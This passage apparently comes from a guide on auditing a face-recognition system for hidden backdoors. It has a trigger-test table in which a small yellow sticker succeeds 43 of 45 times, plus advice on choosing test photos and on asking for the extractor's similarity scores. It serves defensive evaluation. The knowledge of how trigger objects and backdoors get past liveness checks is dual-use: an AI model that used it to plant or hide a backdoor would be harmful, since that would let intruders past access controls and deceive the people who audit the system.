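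| None | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | normal behaviour |
| Thick black glasses | 14 of 45 | 12 of 45 | the glasses hide too much of the face |
| Small yellow sticker | 43 of 45 | 0 of 45 | possible backdoor |

The second result still requires action, because an accomplice could exploit it without poisoning the training data. A clean result for every object tested is weaker evidence, since the trigger may be something the evaluator did not try.

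Pictures taken minutes apart in the same light are better for detection, because a weak backdoor is most likely to appear under those conditions. Pictures from different days give a better estimate of how often an intruder would get in. To avoid missing a backdoor, the evaluator should also ask for the extractor's similarity scores, not just the complete system's decisions, because a liveness check that rejects four out of five trigger pictures can hide a backdoor that works on the fifth.
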